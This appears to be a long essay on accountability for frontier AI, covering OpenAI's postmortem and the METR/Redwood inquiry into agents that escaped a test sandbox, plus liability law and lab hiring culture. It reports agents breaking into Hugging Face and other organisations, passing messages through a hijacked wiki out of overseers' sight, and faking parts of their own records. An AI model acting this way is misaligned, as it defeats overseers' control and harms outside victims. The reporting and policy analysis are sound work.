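The technical report resembles a good blameless postmortem. It gives a timeline almost to the minute, names no employees and lists fixes. For example, the most severe alerts now call staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

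The account is much less detailed about people's decisions. A reader learns that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test on 27 June, but not what they knew, whether they had the authority to stop it, or what the consequences of stopping would have been. A blameless postmortem is supposed to answer these questions. OpenAI said it was reviewing its response processes separately.

California's law did not require any report. A state official told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. The attack had not killed or injured anyone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. A lawyer could argue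 that the agents deceived OpenAI outside such a test when they faked parts of their own records, but would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

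### What METR was allowed to examine

OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

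OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly expected a checker to catch them using it.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. They could not run the main model involved and had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves.

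OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. When they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them much more. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

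Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had described the general problem seven months earlier in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Labs usually give outsiders access through individually negotiated contracts, and can strongly influence what the outsiders examine and publish.

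### What a crash investigator could have demanded

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates plane crashes and some road crashes. It decides for itself what to examine and can subpoena documents and testimony. Engineers from the manufacturer help with the technical work, but they don't write the conclusions and can't release information without permission. In 2018, the Board removed Tesla from an investigation for releasing information without permission. The Board publishes its findings along with much of the evidence.

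The same year, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB examined the car's software, the safety driver's actions, and how Uber managed its testing. It concluded that the company's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash.

METR and Redwood had agreed not to ask most of the equivalent questions about OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the two groups had done a good job but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures." An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have started in May, questioned the people who let the test continue on 27 June, and published the answers without OpenAI's approval. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records but had little success, according to Mission Local.

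METR has called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether training caused a model's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, a process that could take weeks or months.

The NTSB took 20 months to finish its Tempe investigation. METR and Redwood published theirs five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, early enough for other labs to use the findings to check their own tests. The Board also cannot fine anyone or order repairs, but this probably helps it, because people have less reason to hide information from an investigator who cannot punish them. Courts cannot use its conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, either. OpenAI had no such protection, and California sued it over the attack in November.

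### Later disclosures

Hugging Face was one of several victims of escaped agents. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta later reported incidents of its own. If Anthropic found its cases only by going back through its records, other labs that have reported no incidents may not have checked theirs.

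On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed another incident and promised to publish a framework for disclosing such events. Its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything publicly.

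OpenAI also sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. A spokesperson confirmed that it had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. They also don't know which deadline applied, because the EU code sets deadlines by the kind of harm, and the agents had stolen nothing and caused no measurable damage. The FDA's rule on malfunctions would fit such a case better.

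OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents about the break-ins, at Hugging Face in OpenAI's case and at the three organisations in Anthropic's. The AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to leading labs covered security, outside evaluation and how labs monitor the use of their models. One question was whether labs test models in environments the models cannot break out of. These requests have more force than METR's did, because the Commission can fine a company that supplies incomplete information.

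In early December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The legal basis for these investigations is uncertain, because the AI Act exempts research and both labs' agents escaped during tests. The duty to report serious incidents also begins only when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available, which might help the Commission overcome that objection.

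## Who answers for the harm?

The European Commission can fine an AI lab hundreds of millions of euros, but the money would go into the EU's budget, not to anyone a model had hurt. People who want compensation usually have to sue. Over the past century, American courts worked out which company pays when a car or a machine injures someone, and the executives in charge are occasionally held criminally liable. The courts are now deciding how much of this applies to chatbots.

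### Who signs

Every medical device maker that sells in the European Union must have a named person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs a relevant degree and at least a year's experience, or four years' experience. They must make sure the company checks its devices before release and reports serious incidents, and the company may not penalise them for doing this properly.

American prosecutors can charge a device maker's executives personally. Lawyers call this the Park doctrine, after John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in one of the chain's warehouses, and Park said he had left the problem to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive knew about a violation, only that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct it and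 failed to.

Prosecutions like Park's are rare, but the penalties can be heavier than his $250 fine. In 2011, courts sent four executives of the device maker Synthes to prison for five to nine months. The company had tested a bone cement in spinal surgery without the FDA's permission, and three patients had died on the operating table.

Carmakers that follow ISO 26262 appoint a safety manager for each project, and a named person signs the release for production. At level D, they also need the independent assessor. But American car executives face no equivalent of the Park doctrine. In 2015, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges over an ignition switch linked to 124 deaths, but prosecutors charged no individual. The most junior person involved can also end up with the blame. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging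 the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Why most software engineers have no licence

An engineer who approves a bridge design in the United States generally needs a state licence. Because the state can revoke the licence, the engineer has a good reason to refuse an employer who wants approval for something unsafe.

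Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The following year, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, opposed licensing as premature and doubted that it would improve software. Engineers did not yet agree on what a competent software engineer must know, so a licence might give the public false assurance. Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, helped write an ACM report that opposed using the existing licensing system even for safety-critical software. Supporters of licensing, including the Canadian software engineer David Parnas, thought the public needed some way to tell who was fit to write software that could kill people.

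The national council of state licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few engineers had much reason to take it, because most states exempt people from licensing if they work on their employer's own products. The same exemption covers most engineers who design cars and medical devices, so licensing probably doesn't explain why those engineers work more cautiously than web developers.

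### Who can stop a model

Nobody at an AI lab has a role quite like that of a European device maker's compliance officer. California's SB 53 requires the largest labs to describe how they govern safety decisions and protects some employees who report serious dangers. It does not require a lab to name one official who answers personally for a release, and the company pays any fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

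OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations, but the board's safety committee has more formal power. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. In 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He therefore had to balance research against safety, like the OpenAI executive who oversees both.

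Executives of AI labs face civil suits. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing both of ignoring safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

### Strict liability and how software avoided it

An injured person once had to prove that a manufacturer had been negligent. California's Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 1963 in the case of William Greenman, whose home workshop tool had thrown a piece of wood at his forehead. Under the new rule, strict liability, he had to show only that the tool was defective and that the defect had injured him. The court thought the manufacturer should bear the cost because injured customers could not protect themselves. Most other states adopted similar rules.

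A product can be defective because the factory made it badly, because its warnings are inadequate, or because the design itself is unsafe. California courts consider a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits.

Software companies mostly avoided these rules. Their licences typically offer a program "as is" and limit any compensation to roughly what the customer paid. A construction company blamed a software bug for a bid on a Seattle hospital project that was $1.95 million too low, but in 2000 Washington's Supreme Court enforced the licence, which limited the claim to the price of the software. Such clauses are much weaker against claims for physical injury, and they don't bind a bystander who never accepted them. But ordinary business and web software rarely injured anyone physically, so the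 licences covered most of what could go wrong.

Websites gained a second protection in 1996, when Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act barred courts from treating them as the publishers of what their users post. Kenneth Zeran sued America Online after someone posted advertisements there for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed his phone number. He had received death threats and complained to the company repeatedly. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the company was immune even though he had warned it. A device maker that ignored similar warnings about an injury would be breaking the law.

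Section 230 protects platforms less now that plaintiffs attack a platform's design instead of its users' posts. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that in August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state. The law fits chatbots badly in any case, because the company's own model generates the text.

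### Is a chatbot a product?

The first important ruling came in May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies. The company runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app for months, killed himself. The company argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the app's output as speech.

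Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to accept that the output was speech. Whether the app counts as a product matters because, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains, a well-developed body of law applies to products, including strict liability in most states. The ruling only let the case proceed, and no appeals court reviewed it because the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

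In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Raine, who was 16, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their strict liability claim relies on the test of what an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

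OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its lawyers said the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. They also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, because the terms of use prohibit asking for advice about suicide, TechSpot reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that he had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

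General Motors lost a similar argument about misuse in 1968. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering column into his head. The company argued that it had no duty to design for crashes because nobody intends a car to crash. A federal appeals court disagreed, since crashes are a foreseeable result of driving. It is equally foreseeable that some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users will be suicidal. OpenAI had also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working to some extent, but a jury might ask why the conversations continued after so many of them.

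OpenAI has a stronger argument when it disputes causation. A steering column injures a driver directly, whereas a chatbot is one of several influences on what a person decides to do. Causation is even harder to prove when a user harms someone else. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

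In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. National Law Review reported that the plaintiffs accuse the company of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its flattery affected users' mental health. Lawyers filed four more suits in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families were still waiting in December to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

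### Suits by the states

Eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under consumer protection laws. Their main claim is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. This avoids some of the difficulty of proving causation, because the states can focus on whether OpenAI misled its customers. A lab that promises less may therefore be harder to sue, even if its product is more dangerous.

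The states want changes to ChatGPT as well as money. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

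California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. Strict product liability would be a poor fit, because OpenAI had not sold the model that led the attack and nobody was injured. The state instead alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with the public's rights, such as polluting a river. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the challenged practices.

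States have had mixed results applying nuisance law to whole industries. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a case over lead paint in California homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker in 2021. California would also have to connect a risk of future attacks to something a court can order OpenAI to do.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Four nonprofits had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

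A lab sued for negligence would not be excused just because other labs had the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the owner of tugboats that had lost their cargo in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs at the time had none, but radios were cheap compared with the cargo, so the court considered it careless to go without them. The paper argues that courts could similarly use voluntary AI standards as evidence of the precautions a reasonable lab would take.

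### Europe makes software a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and no licence can take away the right to compensation. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

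The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that they introduce through updates or leave in place by failing to supply safety updates. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users could therefore lead to a claim if it caused someone a medically recognised psychological injury.

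In most cases, companies can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence suits AI labs well, since those that argue for iterative deployment already say that some faults appear only after release. But it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the lab tested, and researchers were studying flattery well before April 2025.

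Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it. It doesn't cover purely financial losses either. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over carelessness, but abandoned it in 2025.

### The developer or the company that deploys the model

OpenAI built both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the families know which company to sue. If a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a lab's model and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the fault might lie in the model, in the pharmacy's instructions to it, or in the decision to let a chatbot discuss doses at all.

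Carmakers cannot avoid this kind of claim by blaming a supplier. In 1916, New York's highest court held Buick responsible for a car whose wooden wheel had collapsed. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick was responsible because it had sold the finished car and could have tested the wheel. Carmakers also had to replace tens of millions of Takata airbags, including after Takata went bankrupt in 2017. Device makers have a similar duty for the parts they buy. A supplier can also be liable if its part is defective or if it helped build the part into a dangerous product. Conway applied the second rule in the Garcia case, letting a claim against Google continue because Google had allegedly helped integrate its models into Character.AI.

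Some people working on AI safety want deployers, the companies that put a model to use, to bear much of the responsibility. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, criticises what it calls the "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that a developer can finish making a model safe before shipping it. A bank knows which customers a model will assess, but the developer does not. In 2011, American regulators told banks to manage the risks of the financial models they used, including those bought from others. The EU AI Act also gives deployers duties in high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and a company that adapts a model for such a use can take on the heavier duties of a provider.

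The essay is about where safety experts should work, not who should pay for harm. Airlines and hospitals need safety staff, but employing them does not release an aircraft or device maker from liability for a defect. In a later version, *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, the practitioner accepts that some work has to happen at the labs, since only they can study a model's internals fully and watch for attacks across most of their customers.

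Kierans and colleagues put more of the burden on the developer. They point out that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable if poor security lets an outsider cause harm, and argue that labs should likewise answer for the misuse of their models. The comparison works best for stolen weights or missing safeguards. It is less convincing when a customer deliberately removes a safeguard or ignores a clear warning, because the lab may be unable to prevent this.

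The Buick ruling assumed the company selling the finished product could test the part it had bought. A pharmacy can test a model's answers, but it cannot examine the training data or repair the model, and the lab may replace it with a new version. It would be unfair to make the pharmacy pay alone for a fault only the lab could have found. The lab should pay less, or nothing, if it warned against medical use and the pharmacy went ahead anyway.

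Under the EU directive, a patient who can show that both the lab's model and the pharmacy's chatbot were defective can claim the full amount from either company. The companies then divide the cost, partly according to their contract. Labs usually write those contracts and often limit what they will pay a business customer, so a small deployer could end up paying for a fault it had no way to fix.

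## Where did the people who build frontier AI learn to engineer?

Engineers at an AI lab often have to decide whether a test was good enough or an alarm is worth pursuing, and most of them learned to make such decisions at a university or an earlier employer. Lawsuits and contracts mostly affect the lab after something has gone wrong, when many of these decisions have already been made. At OpenAI, whose workforce is the best documented among the leading labs, many came from web companies, and few seem to have come from industries where an engineering mistake can kill.

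### How a company inherits its habits

Experienced employees bring habits as well as skills to a new job. In *Unpacking Prior Experience* (2009), Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard studied call-centre workers at an American insurance company. Those who had done similar work elsewhere knew more about the job, which improved their performance. But among workers with equal knowledge, those with more of this experience did worse, apparently because they kept to routines that had suited a previous employer.

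Companies also gather people who resemble each other, without anyone having to plan it. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that people apply to organisations that appeal to them, managers choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Sam Altman said so many safety researchers had left OpenAI because his "vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

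The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe noticed in 1965 that industries keep features of the period in which they began, which sociologists now call imprinting. Builders still relied on independent craftsmen, as they had before there were factories, while industries that arose in the age of large offices employed more clerks and professional managers. Founders have to use the methods and workers available to them, and later managers often keep the same arrangement.

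Stinchcombe thought that old arrangements can survive through inertia, but also because they are still the most efficient or because the organisation faces no competition that would force it to change. A lab that keeps releasing models and correcting them may therefore be following an old habit, or may have found that the method still works.

The sociologists James Baron, Michael Hannan and colleagues tested imprinting in the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. From the mid-1990s, they followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked founders how they had originally thought about employing people, asked current chief executives the same question, and tracked each firm's staffing and fortunes. Most of the clear answers fell into five models:

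| Model | Why employees stay | What controls their work | Whom the firm hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Professional judgement | People with exceptional potential |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Colleagues and shared norms | People with the skills for a specific task |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Colleagues and shared norms | People who fit the culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Formal rules | People with the skills for a specific task |
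| Autocracy | Money | Direct supervision | People with the skills for a specific task |

The founder's model predicted how many managers and administrators a firm later employed, even after a different chief executive took over. Firms that changed their model lost more staff, especially the longest-serving, and were more likely to fail. This is good evidence that founding choices last. But the researchers studied how firms treated their employees and did not measure how engineers handled hazards. Founders also described their original ideas from memory.

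### OpenAI's two beginnings

OpenAI's founders included both academic researchers and web entrepreneurs. Sam Altman, one of the founders, ran Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups. Paul Graham co-founded Y Combinator in 2005 and chose Altman to succeed him in 2014, a year before OpenAI began. In the 1990s, Graham had released new versions of Viaweb several times a day. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe and became its chief technology officer, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Y Combinator had funded Stripe.

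This is an unusually direct line from early web software to an AI lab. But OpenAI's history suggests that founding choices don't decide a lab's later culture. OpenAI spent its first years as a nonprofit research group with nothing to sell, and in 2019 it held back the full GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. It became less like that cautious laboratory after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, when it needed thousands of people who could run a web service.

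### Counting former web employees

*OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era* (The Information, 2025) counted about 630 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their employer and had previously worked at Meta. They made up roughly 20% of OpenAI's 3,000 or so employees and had their own channel on the company's messaging system. Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook, had just become OpenAI's chief executive of applications. She said at her first staff meeting that she didn't want to repeat her time at Meta, but this did not reassure everyone. She has since left OpenAI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

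Roughly a quarter of OpenAI's hires came from Google, according to a 2026 Business Insider analysis summarised in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. Nearly half of its hires over three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 employees to more than 4,000 after ChatGPT became popular.

The two analyses seem to count differently. Business Insider describes Simo as the chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company she ran after leaving Facebook, whereas The Information's method would count her as a former Meta employee. Counting only the last employer misses people like her, but counting everyone who ever worked at Meta includes people who interned there for one summer.

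Both also depend on records that contain little detail about people's work. Employees write their own LinkedIn profiles, and some don't have one. A former Apple engineer may have worked on a music app, or on the Apple Watch's heart monitor, which went through the FDA's De Novo review in 2018. A former Google employee may have spent a decade keeping services running or done only research.

The figures also don't prove that OpenAI preferred web engineering habits. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft employ a large share of America's experienced software engineers and AI researchers, so any fast-growing AI company in San Francisco would probably recruit heavily from them. A fairer test would compare OpenAI's hiring with that of other software employers in the same city.

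Because Google tops the list, "Facebook" is also too narrow a label for the engineering culture OpenAI inherited. Google's error budgets come from a more cautious tradition than Facebook's old motto, but both rest on the assumption that a company can usually repair a failure before it does serious damage.

### An engineer's view from inside

*Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) describes what the new recruits built. Calvin French-Owen had co-founded Segment, which sells software for managing customer data, and he worked at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024. He compared the company to early Meta because both had a hugely popular product, immature infrastructure and a desire to move quickly. Engineers at OpenAI had built their own version of TAO, the system Facebook uses to store connections between people and posts.

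French-Owen's description of how people made decisions is better evidence of a copied attitude to risk than the copied database design, since TAO may simply have been a good solution. Small groups started projects without asking permission. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, were in circulation before the company decided to launch one. No central committee set the architecture, and the team that planned to do the work usually made the technical decisions. He saw about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues, and automated tests on the main copy of the code broke more often than he expected.

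About 17 people built Codex in seven weeks. The night before the launch, five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. installing a new version of OpenAI's main server program. They were back for the announcement at 8 a.m. and turned on the feature flags. Over the next 53 days, Codex produced 630,000 proposed changes to public software projects.

OpenAI seems to have adopted Facebook's pace before it had the systems for releasing code quickly that made that pace reasonably safe at Facebook. French-Owen said that internal teams were working hard to fix this. He does not describe the safety testing Codex went through, so his account cannot show whether the seven weeks were too short for it.

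He found more safety work at OpenAI than he thought people who read its critics would expect. Many people worked on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with making biological weapons, while theoretical risks, such as a model seeking power, got less attention. OpenAI did not publish most of this work. He thought everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing.

He also said that managers mostly got researchers to work on a problem by making them curious about it, which may matter more for safety than the long hours. A problem that seemed boring or already solved probably got no attention. This resembles the star model in the Stanford study, where firms hire exceptional people and trust their judgement. It suits discovery, but a lot of safety engineering is repeating dull checks on things that worked last time.

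French-Owen saw one part of OpenAI for a year, and his account is affectionate. He warned against treating the company as a single culture. He thought it had started out like Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and had then produced a popular consumer app by accident. The longest-serving employees were the most likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit, but there were few of them. After a year, he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues, so most of the staff had little time to absorb older habits before teaching newcomers themselves.

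The Stanford researchers would have expected such a change to drive out long-serving staff, and some did leave over it. The founders of Anthropic had already left OpenAI by 2021. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, followed in 2024, complaining that "shiny products" took priority over safety. But French-Owen attributed about 70% of leaders' departures to growth so fast that nearly everyone's job had changed.

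### A different comparison with Facebook

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because the company had introduced advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she compared OpenAI's path with Facebook's. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she described users' conversations as an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but Hitzig expected those promises to weaken because advertising gave the company "strong incentives to override its own rules."

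Facebook's history makes this plausible. It once let users vote on policy changes, then abandoned the votes in 2012. But Hitzig was writing about revenue, and a company that depended on advertising could follow the same path without employing anyone from Facebook. The effects of hiring and revenue are hard to separate at OpenAI because it recruited people who knew how to run an advertising business around the time it was starting one.

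### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

Comparable counts for other labs are scarce. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). It also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

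These numbers track moves between employers, so they don't measure what share of Anthropic's staff came from web companies. They do suggest that the labs exchange people and therefore habits. The Information's *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies* found that Google's two AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, had trained many of the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Cohere.

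Anthropic's concern with safety has attracted some researchers from its rivals, but this selects mostly among people who already build AI. Someone can worry a great deal about catastrophic risk and still have learned to write and release software at Google. Anthropic also recruited directly from the web industry, and in 2024 it made Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, its chief product officer.

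Google DeepMind is part of a web company, so it hardly needed to hire people to bring in web engineering habits. Google bought the original DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023. The lab trains its models in Google's data centres and releases them through Google's products.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has a different background. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he prefers recent graduates to experienced people for most core technical jobs. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank, examined about 200 of the lab's researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

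Few of those researchers can have learned their habits at Facebook's or Google's American offices, yet DeepSeek released model after model and published the weights. A lab evidently doesn't need many Silicon Valley veterans to release quickly. But China has its own fast-moving internet companies, and a graduate can pick up an industry's expectations without working in it.

### Researchers, physicists, moderators and security experts

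Web engineers usually join a lab to turn its models into products. The people who train the models more often come from academic machine learning, where researchers compete to raise scores on shared tests and publish their results within weeks. A failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't normally injure anyone. French-Owen saw both backgrounds in OpenAI's code, which mixed libraries written by ten-year Google veterans with throwaway programs written by new PhDs.

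Physicists had a large influence on both OpenAI and Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish all trained in physics before they helped found Anthropic. In 2020, while Amodei and McCandlish still worked at OpenAI, the three and several colleagues showed that a language model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters. Physicists are good at finding such regularities. But a curve of average error is little help to a car engineer doing a hazard analysis, who looks for a rare combination of circumstances in which an otherwise dependable system hurts somebody.

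AI developers also inherited content moderation from social media. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's early rules on what users could post and later became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety. Moderators define what is unacceptable, train software to detect it and measure how much gets through. They are familiar with many of the practical risks on French-Owen's list, including hate speech and self-harm. Their methods suit frequent harms that a company can reduce gradually, but not a failure that must never happen even once.

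Security experts are more used to planning for the worst case, because they assume an intelligent attacker will look for any weakness. OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board in 2024. Labs have also borrowed methods from security and from biosafety, the safe handling of dangerous organisms, but a lab can adopt a method without employing many people trained in it.

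### The missing engineers

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and criticised its reliance on trial and error. He had supervised the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that in three and a half years he had, to his knowledge, never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) also reported this passage. Constantin quotes Robinson as adding that AI companies don't know how to do such work, "but other people do".

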